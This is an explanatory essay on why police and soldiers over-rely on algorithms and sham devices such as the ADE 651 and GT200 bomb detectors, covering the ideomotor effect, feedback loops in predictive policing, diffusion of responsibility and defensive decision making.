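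Another reason is the effort needed to disagree. A patrol officer can ignore a predicted hotspot by driving somewhere else. An officer who disagreed with VioGén had to change the score, and a higher score meant more work because police had to reassess high-risk cases within seven days, compared with every 60 days for low-risk cases. The organisation's rules matter too. Selten and colleagues cite research by Albert Meijer and colleagues in which Dutch officers treated predictive policing software as a "helping hand", whereas German officers found it harder to depart from its recommendations.

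People who have to justify their decisions do not always defer to software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-maltreatment hotline where a fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation. They had other information about each family, which probably helped them notice the errors. The paper also cites earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. It may therefore matter whether an organisation demands reasons only from those who overrule the computer or also from those who agree with it.

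The reports from the pandemic suggest that time pressure makes people rely more on algorithms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites studies in which people relied more on decision aids when they were hurried or had complex tasks. The Dutch officers answered a survey alone, while officers in the field often work in small teams and have to decide quickly. The Dutch officers were also new to the software. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias has appeared mainly where systems have long been reliable, so officers might become more deferential after years of good advice.

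### Advice that only confirms

Officers who follow a program only when it agrees with them will avoid some of its errors, but they won't use it to correct any of their own. Suppose an officer working alone chooses the right one of two options in 70 cases out of 100, a program does so in 80, and their mistakes are independent. The program will be right in 24 of the officer's 30 wrong cases and make the same mistake in the other six. An officer who rejects all contrary advice will miss those 24 corrections and still be right in only 70 cases.

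If a coin toss replaced the program, the officer would still be right in 70 cases, so the results would not show that the new tool is worthless. But the coin toss would match the officer's decision in 15 of the 30 mistaken cases, and the officer may be more confident in those decisions and less willing to look for contrary evidence.

This also limits what fairer software can achieve. Selten and colleagues point out that if officers' judgement is biased, the recommendations of a program without that bias will conflict with it in just the cases where officers need correcting, and they are likely to trust the program less in those cases. If a program has learned the same bias from past police records, its recommendations will match the officers' judgement, but this agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems because the two are not independent.

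## Why does a useless tool seem to work, even after it has failed a test?

A dowsing-type bomb detector tends to point where the person holding it already suspects something, because that person's hand moves the antenna. At a checkpoint, the antenna may swing towards a car that already looked suspicious, and when soldiers search the car, they sometimes find a gun. When the device misses a bomb, the car drives on and nobody at the checkpoint sees the failure. An officer who has watched several finds and no failures therefore has some reason to doubt a scientist who reports that the device does nothing.

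### How a hand moves an antenna

The ideomotor effect consists of small, unconscious muscle movements guided by expectation. The French chemist Michel-Eugène Chevreul studied it in 1812 with an iron ring on a hemp thread, which supposedly swung by itself when someone held it above certain substances. *Chevreul's Report on the Mysterious Oscillations of the Hand-Held Pendulum* (Spitz and Marcuard, 2001) includes a translation of the letter in which he later described his experiments.

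When Chevreul held the ring over mercury, it swung. When he slid a pane of glass between the two, it slowed and stopped, as if the glass had blocked some force. He then rested his arm on a wooden support and moved the support from his shoulder towards his hand. The ring swung less and less, and stopped once the support held his fingers still. Finally he tried the experiment blindfolded. The swinging soon died away and did not start again during the next quarter of an hour, although someone was sliding the glass in and out without his knowledge.

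Chevreul concluded that he had set the ring swinging with an arm movement too small to feel, and that watching it swing had made him move more. Wondering whether the glass would stop the ring was enough to stop it. Once he understood this, he could no longer make the ring swing as it had before. The physiologist William Carpenter named the effect in 1852.

A hinged antenna exaggerates small movements in a similar way. If the handgrip is exactly upright, the antenna can rest in any direction. If the grip tilts to one side, gravity pulls the antenna round towards the lower side. For a uniform rod that starts at right angles to the tilt, and ignoring friction,

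angular acceleration = (3 × g × sin θ) / (2 × L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of tilt and L is the rod's length. A 25-centimetre antenna on a grip tilted by only two degrees would turn 20 degrees in about 0.6 seconds. An operator who expects something in the car on the left therefore only has to roll the wrist very slightly. The operator sees the antenna move but doesn't feel the wrist move, so the device seems to be acting by itself. Mind Hacks' *What makes the ouija board move* (2013) describes this as witnessing a movement without "owning" it.

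This can make a demonstration persuasive. Rod Nordland's *Iraq Swears by Bomb Detector U.S. Sees as Useless* (New York Times, 2009) describes an interview with Major General Jehad al-Jabiri, head of the Iraqi interior ministry's directorate for combating explosives. The general put a grenade and a machine pistol in plain view in his office. The ADE 651 pointed to them every time a policeman held it but failed in both of a reporter's attempts, and the general told the reporter, "You need more training."

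The policeman could see the weapons and presumably expected the antenna to find them. The demonstration could not rule out that he tilted it on purpose. But he need not have been cheating, since Chevreul's own results with the pendulum changed when he stopped believing in it. When a device fails for a sceptic, a believer can easily blame the sceptic's lack of skill.

In a blind test the operator has no such expectation to follow. That would explain why the Mexican officers always found their sample when they knew where it was and seldom when they did not. An earlier test of the DKL LifeGuard, a supposed detector of hidden people, also compared these two conditions, according to Sandia Lab News. A manager from the manufacturer first used the device while he could see which of five crates held a person, and then searched without knowing. Sandia National Laboratories concluded that the device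 performed no better than chance.

### Clever Hans and the detection dogs

An operator's expectations can also affect an animal. A column in Prachatai English, a Thai news site, compares the GT200 with Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof and was right about 90 percent of the time. An official panel that included teachers, a vet and a circus manager found no fraud. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answers, and the horse's success rate collapsed. Questioners who knew the answer had tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop when they relaxed.

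The panel was right that nobody was cheating, but an honest questioner could still give the answer away. Von Osten rejected Pfungst's conclusion and went on exhibiting the horse.

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) looked for a similar effect in dogs that search for drugs and explosives. They recruited 18 dogs and their handlers from American law-enforcement agencies. According to UC Davis Health (2011), an agency had certified each team, and the searches took place in a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained either substance.

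Each team searched four rooms twice, for 144 searches in all. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of the scents their dogs knew, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper marked the location of a scent. None of the rooms contained any drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. The researchers also hid sausages and tennis balls in one room with red paper and one without, to tempt the dogs.

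Handlers reported 225 alerts. Only 21 of the 144 searches produced none, according to AviationPros, a trade publication, so about 85 percent of the searches included at least one false alert. The spots where handlers reported them were also revealing:

| Spot in the room | Alerts reported there, in 36 searches |
|---|---|
| Red paper only | 32 |
| Red paper and a decoy scent | 30 |
| Decoy scent only | 17 |

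The paper, which meant something only to the handlers, attracted more alerts than the sausages and toys, which interested the dogs. The total number of alerts was about the same in rooms with and without paper, so the paper mostly changed where handlers reported them. Handlers may have reported so many alerts in the rooms without paper because they had heard that those rooms could contain scents too.

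It is less clear how the handlers' beliefs had this effect. A dog might have responded to a glance or a pause, as Hans did, or a handler might have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert. The researchers relied on handlers to report alerts, so they could not tell which had happened. Lit, a former dog handler, called for a repeat of the study with video recordings. She also said the results did not mean these teams were unable to do their jobs.

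A later experiment did use video and found less influence from handlers. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, had 20 professional and 39 amateur teams search three areas, the last of which was empty. They told half of the handlers that there were exactly two hidden scents and did not tell the others how many there were. The two groups gave similar numbers of false alerts. But the informed handlers were no less likely to report expecting a scent in the last area, so this was a weak test of whether handlers' beliefs affect alerts. In the empty area, 40 percent of the professional teams gave a false alert, even though nobody had misled them.

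Unlike the antenna, a trained dog can smell explosives. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, the highest false alert rate for teams in realistic searches at any of three sites was 15 percent. A handler's expectations can make a dog less accurate, but a dowsing rod gives no information beyond what its operator already expects. Researchers can reduce the handler's influence, as in a test described in *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, where handlers turned their backs until a light showed whether the dog was right.

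### What soldiers see at a checkpoint

Suppose that 10,000 cars pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them carry bombs. The antenna points at one car in five at random, and the soldiers thoroughly search every car it points at and no others. On average, the results would be:

| | Bomb in the car | No bomb in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna points, soldiers search | 2 found | 1,998 false alarms |
| Antenna does not point, car drives on | 8 missed | 7,992 correctly let through |

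The soldiers find out whether a car holds a bomb only for the 2,000 cars in the top row. They remember finding the two bombs, which may have saved their lives. The eight cars with missed bombs look exactly like the 7,992 harmless cars as they drive away.

To see that the device is useless, the soldiers would need to search another 2,000 cars that the antenna had not pointed to. On average, they would find two more bombs, as many as in the cars it picked. But few commanders would order these searches, and even then the numbers of bombs would be so small that luck could hide a large difference between the two groups. A blind test with 20 hidden samples gives a much clearer answer in an afternoon.

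The ADE 651's maker advertised that the device could detect guns, ammunition, drugs, ivory and even truffles, as well as bombs. If one car in 100 contained any of these other items, 2,000 searches would turn up about 20 such cars. Each would look like a success for the device, even though the search itself had found the item.

The device can also do better than chance when its operator does. Suppose soldiers are good at spotting nervous drivers and cars that sit low at the back, and would find 5 of the 10 bombs if they chose 2,000 cars by eye. If their suspicions guide the antenna through the ideomotor effect, they will find the same five bombs with the device in hand. According to Saiyasombut, Thailand's defence minister said in 2012 that soldiers had found many bombs using the GT200. That could be true, but the soldiers could have found just as many without it.

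The failures are much harder to see. On one day in November 2009, two New York Times employees with firearms licences took two AK-47 rifles and ammunition by car through nine Baghdad checkpoints equipped with the ADE 651, and no one detected the weapons. The soldiers and police there had no way of knowing they had missed them.

When a detector misses a bomb, the explosion that reveals the mistake usually happens somewhere else. In ASIS International's *Detecting a Fake*, the sceptical investigator Benjamin Radford points out that people first help the injured and look for the culprit, and may never ask why a detector did not work. After suicide bombers killed 155 people in Baghdad on 25 October 2009, however, surveillance video suggested that they had driven two tons of explosives past at least one checkpoint where the ADE 651 was normally used.

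In November, al-Jabiri still cited the fall in Baghdad bombings since 2007 as evidence that the device worked. American officials credited the fall to their extra troops and to Iraqi insurgents who had turned against al-Qaeda. The overall number of bombings is a poor test of a detector when so much else is changing.

### How officers excuse false alarms

In the example, 1,998 of the 2,000 searches find no bomb. That ought to make soldiers suspicious of the device, but false alarms are normal in security work. Airport scanners and smoke alarms produce them too, so a soldier can accept them as a side effect of a sensitive machine. Cottam (2013) argues in *For sale* that this is why the ADE 651's false alarms did so little to damage its reputation.

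Some excuses made a false alarm look like a success. Nordland reported that when police found no weapons in a car, they might say the antenna had reacted to perfume, air freshener or gold fillings in the driver's teeth. According to Al-Monitor's *Fake bomb detectors still endanger Iraqis*, officers in January 2015 were still asking drivers whether they had perfume with them or had been to the dentist.

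Suppose that half of all cars contain perfume, an air freshener or someone with a dental filling. An officer who asks about them after every false alarm will get an apparent explanation for about 1,000 of the 1,998. About half of the other 8,000 cars contain the same things, but the officer never asks their drivers because the antenna did not react. This is a form of confirmation bias, because the officer collects only the cases that fit. Some Iraqis were not convinced and called the ADE 651 the "detector of dental fillings".

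Defenders of the device also commonly blamed its failures on the operator, who they said had to be rested, with a steady pulse and body temperature. Cottam quotes an Iraqi police officer who said, "If we are tense, the device doesn't work correctly," and who tried to relax and clear the mind before using it. Almost anyone looking for car bombs is tense, so defenders can nearly always use this excuse.

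Considering an operator's tension would be reasonable if operators measured it before each search and then compared calm searches with tense ones. But they seem to have invoked it only after a failure. If people credit the device for correct signals and blame the operator for wrong ones, no results at the checkpoint can count against the device.

### Arrests that seem to confirm a forecast

Predictive policing software can create a similar false impression. Police look for crime where the program sends them, and the crimes they find there go into the data for the next forecast. Crimes in places without patrols can go unnoticed, like anything hidden in the cars that nobody searched.

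In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. The estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then took an algorithm published by the company PredPol and ran it on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have directed police to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. In a second simulation, they assumed officers would discover 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then forecast an increasing share of crime in the places it was already targeting.

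The simulation shows what could happen, but not what PredPol's software did in a real city. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac did not use the company's actual predictions. PredPol told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which following the algorithm did not significantly change the racial make-up of arrests. Although Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, a real trial is still better evidence about arrests than a simulation.

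Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how strong the feedback could become. Imagine an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol the area it stands for and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The probability that the next added ball is red is

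(n_A × λ_A) / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for each area, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. An area with more balls gets more patrols, which discover more crimes and add more balls. If the chance is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B. If the two areas are equally criminal, their shares of the patrols settle at levels that depend on the starting balls and on luck, so the police never learn that the areas are alike.

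In reality, residents also report crimes, including in places that police don't patrol. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the same example, area A ends up with about 46 percent of patrols, close to its 48 percent share of crime. If discoveries have nine times the weight of reports, A gets only about 38 percent. The problem should therefore be much worse for drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report.

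The feedback doesn't always grow steadily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing (2026)* used real crime data from Baltimore and found that racial bias increased in most scenarios. In others, a shift in where crimes occurred moved police attention to different neighbourhoods and changed which race received more of it.

Extra patrols can raise arrest counts in predicted areas even if the program is no better than chance at choosing them. An officer who spent the same hours in another area might have made just as many arrests. But to a patrol officer, arrests in a predicted area seem to prove the forecast right.

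### Why a failed test may not change minds

A blind test removes most of these illusions, but people still have to accept the result. The Thai sergeant who rated the GT200 70 to 80 percent effective could not easily accept it. If the device found the right box 75 percent of the time, the chance of four or fewer successes in 20 trials would be about 1 in 2.6 million. Anyone who wants to keep that belief has to find fault with the test, and can reuse the excuses for false alarms, because operators can be tired or tense in a test too.

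Psychologists have studied several reasons why people might keep believing in a tool after it has failed a test. One is belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been withdrawn. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated it in 1975. They showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the real note in each pair. They told some students they had got 24 right and others only 10, but they had assigned these scores at random.

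The researchers then revealed that the scores were fake, but students who had received a high score still thought they were better at the task than students who had received a low one. This was probably because they had already thought of explanations for their success or failure, and these still seemed true after the scores were discredited. In a second experiment, the effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them.

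Thailand's supreme commander said that he had seen the GT200 find explosives. His case differs from the students' because they learned that their scores were entirely fictitious, whereas soldiers carrying the GT200 may really have found bombs. The test implied that any such finds had another cause, such as luck, suspicion or a thorough search. People do not easily work this out for themselves, so his mistake was more understandable than the students'.

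A closely related phenomenon is the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after learning that it was wrong. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The students first read that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often if the messages gave another cause, such as arson.

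An announcement that the GT200 performs no better than chance has the same weakness as the bare correction, because it doesn't explain how soldiers found bombs while using the device. But there is no direct evidence that this kept Thai or Iraqi officers using the devices, and some of them may never have received a clear correction. The Iraqi police major had no written order to stop using the ADE 651 in 2016, which shows poor communication regardless of what the major believed.

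Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing choice because one is responsible for it. Barry Staw tested it in 1976 by asking 240 business students to play a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others read that a previous executive had made the choice. The students then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it go badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The average in every other group was under $10 million.

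This fits some of the detectors' buyers. Al-Jabiri was a major purchaser of the ADE 651. In November 2009, Baghdad's military command announced the purchase of another 100 detection devices, although the Americans considered the ADE 651 useless. Thailand's defence minister, who had helped to run the air force when it bought its first GT200s, said of the test findings that "we'll have to see who's lying". But Thailand stopped buying the GT200 after its test, so its commanders defended an old investment without adding to it, a weaker form of escalation.

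Most of this research was on students, who had little to lose and only a short time to think, but there is some evidence from experienced professionals. In 1997, Staw and two colleagues reported that Californian banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left, presumably because the new managers had not approved those loans. This suggests that responsibility can affect large decisions outside the laboratory. But nobody ran such a study on the officers who used the GT200 or the ADE 651. Public statements are weak evidence of what a general privately believed, because an official who faces questions about a purchase has good reason to defend it even without believing in it.

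The officers' statements are also inconsistent. When General Prayuth defended the GT200 in July 2012, he added that he would respect any scientific test that proved him wrong, although the Thai government had already published one. He may have forgotten it, rejected it or wanted to end the conversation. Saiyasombut reports that two other Thai users, the forensic science institute and the narcotics board, had apparently stopped using the device by then, even though the institute's head had defended it after the test.

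Many Iraqi officers did not believe the ADE 651 bomb detector worked. In Al Arabiya's *Iraq still uses phony bomb detectors* (2013), an army captain said that even the soldier holding the device had no confidence in it. A Baghdad policeman called it "a 100 percent failure" and said he would check cars with a mop if ordered to.

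## Who feels responsible when the machine is wrong?

One Baghdad policeman would have checked cars with a mop if ordered to. If anyone blamed him for a missed bomb, he could say he was following orders. Even without such an order, people who share a decision with a machine, or with colleagues who are supposed to check it, may feel less need to get it right themselves. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. There is good evidence that it happens among people and a little evidence that it happens when people work with machines, but the main experiments did not test police officers or soldiers. Officers may also follow a machine because that is safer for their careers, whether or not they feel responsible for the decision.

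### From bystanders to machines

The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the best-known demonstration in 1968. Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. One voice, a recording, then began to sound like someone having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent when students believed one other person was listening, and to 31 percent when they believed four others were.

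The students couldn't see or hear how anyone else was reacting, so they were not copying other people's calm. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in. They seem to have cared about the victim but been less sure it was up to them to act.

If each of n people acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of them acts is

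1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five listeners has a 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 84 percent, almost exactly what it was with one listener. The four extra people would leave the victim's chances about the same. Likewise, a police force could add more people to check a computer's output without making it more likely that someone catches an error.

Real emergencies often turn out better. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them. But people can see that a fight needs breaking up, and nobody can see that a face match needs checking. Failing to check may have more in common with social loafing, which is making less effort in a group than alone. In a 1979 experiment by Latané and two colleagues, people asked to shout as loudly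 as they could made about 82 percent as much noise as they did alone when they thought one other person was shouting too, and 74 percent when they thought five others were.

Mosier and Skitka proposed that people treat an automated aid as another member of the team, often a more capable one, and leave part of the work to it. On this view, people stop checking because it seems to be someone else's job, whereas the attentional account holds that they stop because they are busy and checking rarely finds an error. Both accounts predict the same errors, but a lighter workload should help if the problem is attention, while making someone answerable for the result should help if it is responsibility.

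Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues (2023) tested the team idea with 42 people who inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had supposedly already checked and marked. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups spent about the same amount of time on the boards, looked at about the same amount of each one, and gave similar ratings of their effort and their responsibility for the task.

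This is good evidence that people search less attentively after a machine has already searched, but it does not show that they felt less responsible. Either they did not notice the change in themselves, or their sense of responsibility had little to do with how attentively they searched. A supervisor who asks operators whether they take responsibility for their matches may therefore get a sincere "yes" from people who are missing errors.

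A machine may also have to look as if it is acting before people feel less responsible for the result. In experiments by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues (2020), people gave up points to stop a balloon from bursting. They felt less in control of the result when a small robot could also stop the balloon, but not when a simple air pump replaced the robot. A detector with a swinging antenna seems to act by itself, even though it has no more inside it than the pump.

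### Which kinds of accountability help

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias in the simulated cockpit. They told some students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or one aspect of it afterwards. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for quick responses or for keeping the joystick target centred did not help in the same way.

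A student who expects to be asked about speed has a reason not to stop and check a gauge. A police force that judges investigators mainly by how quickly they make arrests could discourage checking in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

The result was weaker for professionals. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable, but the instruction had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, found after the main test had shown no effect. Feeling accountable might make pilots careful, or careful pilots might be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports its results in terms of whether people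 perceived themselves as accountable.

The difference may arise because pilots already know they will have to answer for their mistakes, so a researcher's instruction adds little. If so, such an instruction might add little for police officers too.

Adding a second person did not help in either of the two main experiments. Skitka and colleagues found that pairs of students were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Mosier and colleagues got a similar result with professional aircrews in 2001. Some crew members remembered seeing other signs of an engine fire that had never appeared, so a colleague in the next seat did not reliably correct a false memory.

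These experiments don't prove that diffusion of responsibility was the cause. Two people who both look at the alert and not at the gauges will make the same mistake even if each feels fully responsible. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to tell one member of each pair that checking the gauges was that person's job alone.

The evidence on accountability is suggestive but thin. Most of it comes from one group of researchers who studied students and pilots around 2000. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins notes how little research covers accountability when people work with automation. Police officers are also in a different position from the people in these studies, because the experimenters knew the right answer and could hold participants to it, whereas a police force may never find out that a match was wrong.

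### How a wrong match passes from hand to hand

A face search divides responsibility among people who may never meet, and each has some reason to think another has done the checking.

The vendor can say that its software only suggests candidates and that the police make the decision. The police may assume that the vendor has tested the product. In Robert Williams's case, DataWorks Plus, which supplied Michigan's system, had built it with other companies' algorithms and told Kashmir Hill of the New York Times that it did not formally measure the system's accuracy or bias. Such arrangements are common. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) points out that organisations that start to use AI rarely make all the important decisions about the system themselves.

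The operator who runs the search can pass on a doubtful candidate because an investigator will look into it, and the investigator can assume that a trained operator would not have sent a poor match. The inspectorate found in 2026 that some investigators in England and Wales did not even know that a match was only a lead.

A prosecutor mostly sees the file the investigator has put together, which may contain a witness's identification but no sign that software chose the suspect. In 2024 the Washington Post found that American police often did not disclose their use of face recognition, and in some reports wrote only that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means". A prosecutor who reads such a report cannot know there is a computer match to question.

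A judge who signs an arrest warrant usually relies on the same file and on the prosecutor's approval. Williams's lawyers alleged that the warrant request omitted the fact that the witness had seen the theft only on video. The county prosecutor later apologised and admitted that her office should not have brought the case based on the police investigation.

Suppose that each person in the chain catches a share c of the wrong matches that arrive. If they check independently, the share of wrong matches that gets past all of them is

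(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × … × (1 − cₙ)

If an operator, investigator, prosecutor and judge each independently caught 80 percent of wrong matches, fewer than 2 in 1,000 would get through. If each was less careful because of the others and caught only 30 percent, 240 would get through. If the prosecutor and judge also saw only what the investigator wrote, they might catch almost nothing the investigator missed. That would leave two real checks, and 490 in 1,000 would get through. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why approval by four people may give much less protection than four independent checks.

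Dividing the work makes sense, because a judge has no training in comparing faces and an operator cannot go out and ask where a suspect was on the night of the crime. But when nobody records which checks have been done, everyone later in the process has to guess.

The audits of British forces in 2026 found weaknesses of this kind. In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had stressed the need for clear policies and defined roles in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). On 18 August it reported on five forces in England and Wales. According to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the regulator wanted clearer senior oversight and accountability, and wanted forces to make sure that staff understood their roles and responsibilities. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted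 all of them at least in part.

Inexperience may explain some of this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a growing number of forces were introducing live face recognition without having used it in public places. But Leicestershire Police had used retrospective searches since 2015. The ICO found a reasonable level of assurance there and still recommended technical training for staff in data protection roles, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

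The audits measured compliance with data protection law, not whether anyone felt less responsible or whether unclear roles had led to a wrongful arrest. Essex Police took responsibility without waiting for the regulator. Before its audit, it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias and paused its live deployments.

Responsibility for supervising the police is divided too. The government plans an independent watchdog, and its consultation suggested a single regulator to take over the roles of the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras and the forensic science regulator. The ICO supported the idea but expected to keep its own role. Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use* reports that the ICO warned that different oversight bodies could then reach inconsistent or contradictory decisions. A force given conflicting advice could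 follow whichever is more convenient.

### The moral crumple zone

When something goes badly wrong, people usually look for someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that they often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

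Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water in one part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

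Press coverage in the following weeks blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about the blockages, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information. The argument is about how much blame the operators deserved compared with people who had more control and were further away.

A more recent case that Elish mentions ended similarly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

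The idea fits the bomb detectors well. A soldier holding a GT200 had no control over whether it found a bomb, because nothing in the device could detect one. Yet defenders of these devices explained failures by saying the handlers were tired, tense or badly trained. As long as people accepted this, each failure damaged the soldier's reputation instead of the device's.

Elish's idea of a person whose responsibility exceeds their control fits the wrongful arrests less well. The detectives in Detroit had time to find out where Robert Williams had been, and the software did not prevent them from doing so. Holding them responsible is not unfair in Elish's sense, but it becomes unfair if it excuses managers who gave them a search tool and no training. A better example is the operator of a live system, who has a few seconds to judge an alert while someone walks away.

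### Who paid for the GT200

Blame for a faulty device does not always fall on the person using it. Thai courts did not punish the soldiers who used the GT200 to check cars, and by September 2018 nobody who had bought the device for the army had faced charges either.

That month a Bangkok court sentenced Suthiwat Wattanakit, an executive of the supplier AVIA Satcom, to nine years in prison for fraud. Thai PBS World reports that his company had sold eight detectors to a royal guards regiment for 9 million baht. The court cleared two of his staff, and he planned to appeal. His lawyer argued that the company had not tested the devices because they counted as military equipment, which private citizens could not use, and that it had only ordered what the buyer specified.

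Free Malaysia Today's *Thai junta says no lessons needed from bogus bomb detector order* quotes Prawit Wongsuwon, who was defence minister when the army ordered the detectors and second in command of the military government when he spoke. "We did nothing wrong so what is the lesson?" he said. He said tests at the time of purchase had worked, but did not explain how the military had reached that conclusion.

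The supplier relied on the buyer's specifications, and the buyer relied on tests that it did not describe. The sales in this case came to about $275,000, just over 1 percent of the roughly $20 million that Thai forces had spent on the devices. Soldiers had detained hundreds of people after sweeps with the GT200, some of whom spent years in custody.

This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for others' failures. The men whom courts convicted, Suthiwat in Thailand and the sellers in Britain, had made money from a fraud. The officials who could have demanded a blind test before spending the money escaped. The two patterns can exist together because after a single missed bomb, people ask who was holding the detector, while a bad purchase involves committees, ministers and suppliers who can all blame one another.

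This is weak evidence about psychology, because diffusion of responsibility is a claim about what people feel, and a minister who denies wrongdoing to reporters may or may not feel responsible. Officials also do not always escape punishment. Iraq imprisoned al-Jabiri, the general who had championed the ADE 651, though for corruption rather than for failing to test the device.

### When obeying the machine is the safer choice

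An officer who feels fully responsible and doubts the machine may still follow its advice. In defensive decision making, people choose an option they think is second best for the organisation because it protects them better from blame. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that people may follow a computer's advice for this reason.

Suppose an alert has a probability q of being right. Let M be the personal cost to the officer of ignoring an alert that proves right, and W the cost of obeying one that proves wrong. An officer who cares only about these costs will obey when

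q × M > (1 − q) × W, or q > W / (W + M)

If ignoring a correct alert would end an officer's career and obeying a wrong one would mean a few minutes of paperwork, the first penalty might be 100 times as bad as the second. An officer trying to minimize their own expected penalty should then obey any alert with more than about a 1 percent chance of being right. If the force made the penalty for a wrongful stop ten times as large, the threshold would rise to about 9 percent. The officer should then ignore an alert with a 5 percent chance of being right, which they should have obeyed before, even though their opinion of the machine had not changed.

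A useless detector can influence a soldier in the same way. The antenna's movement is unrelated to whether a car holds a bomb, but it affects what happens to the soldier afterwards. If the antenna pointed at a car and the soldier let it through, an inquiry can ask why. If the antenna stayed still, the soldier can reply that the device cleared the car. Following the antenna therefore protects the soldier from blame in both cases, while carefully searching a car that the device has cleared takes effort and adds no protection.

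There is evidence for each part of this argument, but none from officers using these tools. Florian Artinger and colleagues (2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration and found that about 80 percent had made defensive decisions. On average, a quarter of the managers' most important decisions were defensive. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, people were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the system had recommended an unusual treatment, they were no less inclined to hold the doctor liable for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. Following a machine may be safest when it recommends what everyone expects, which for a police officer could well be stopping the suspect.

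American officers also pay little of their own money for a wrongful arrest. Schwartz (2014) found that officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money that plaintiffs received in civil rights cases against the police. Their employers paid nearly all the rest. An officer can still lose a promotion or a reputation, so W is not zero.

Officers do not always act on alerts, however. The operators in London's live trials rejected over a third of the alerts that Fussey and Murray analysed, which would be strange if ignoring an alert were much riskier than acting on it. Perhaps the operators were more conscientious than the formula assumes, but two researchers were watching them, which may have made a mistaken stop riskier than usual.

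## Why do machine outputs carry authority?

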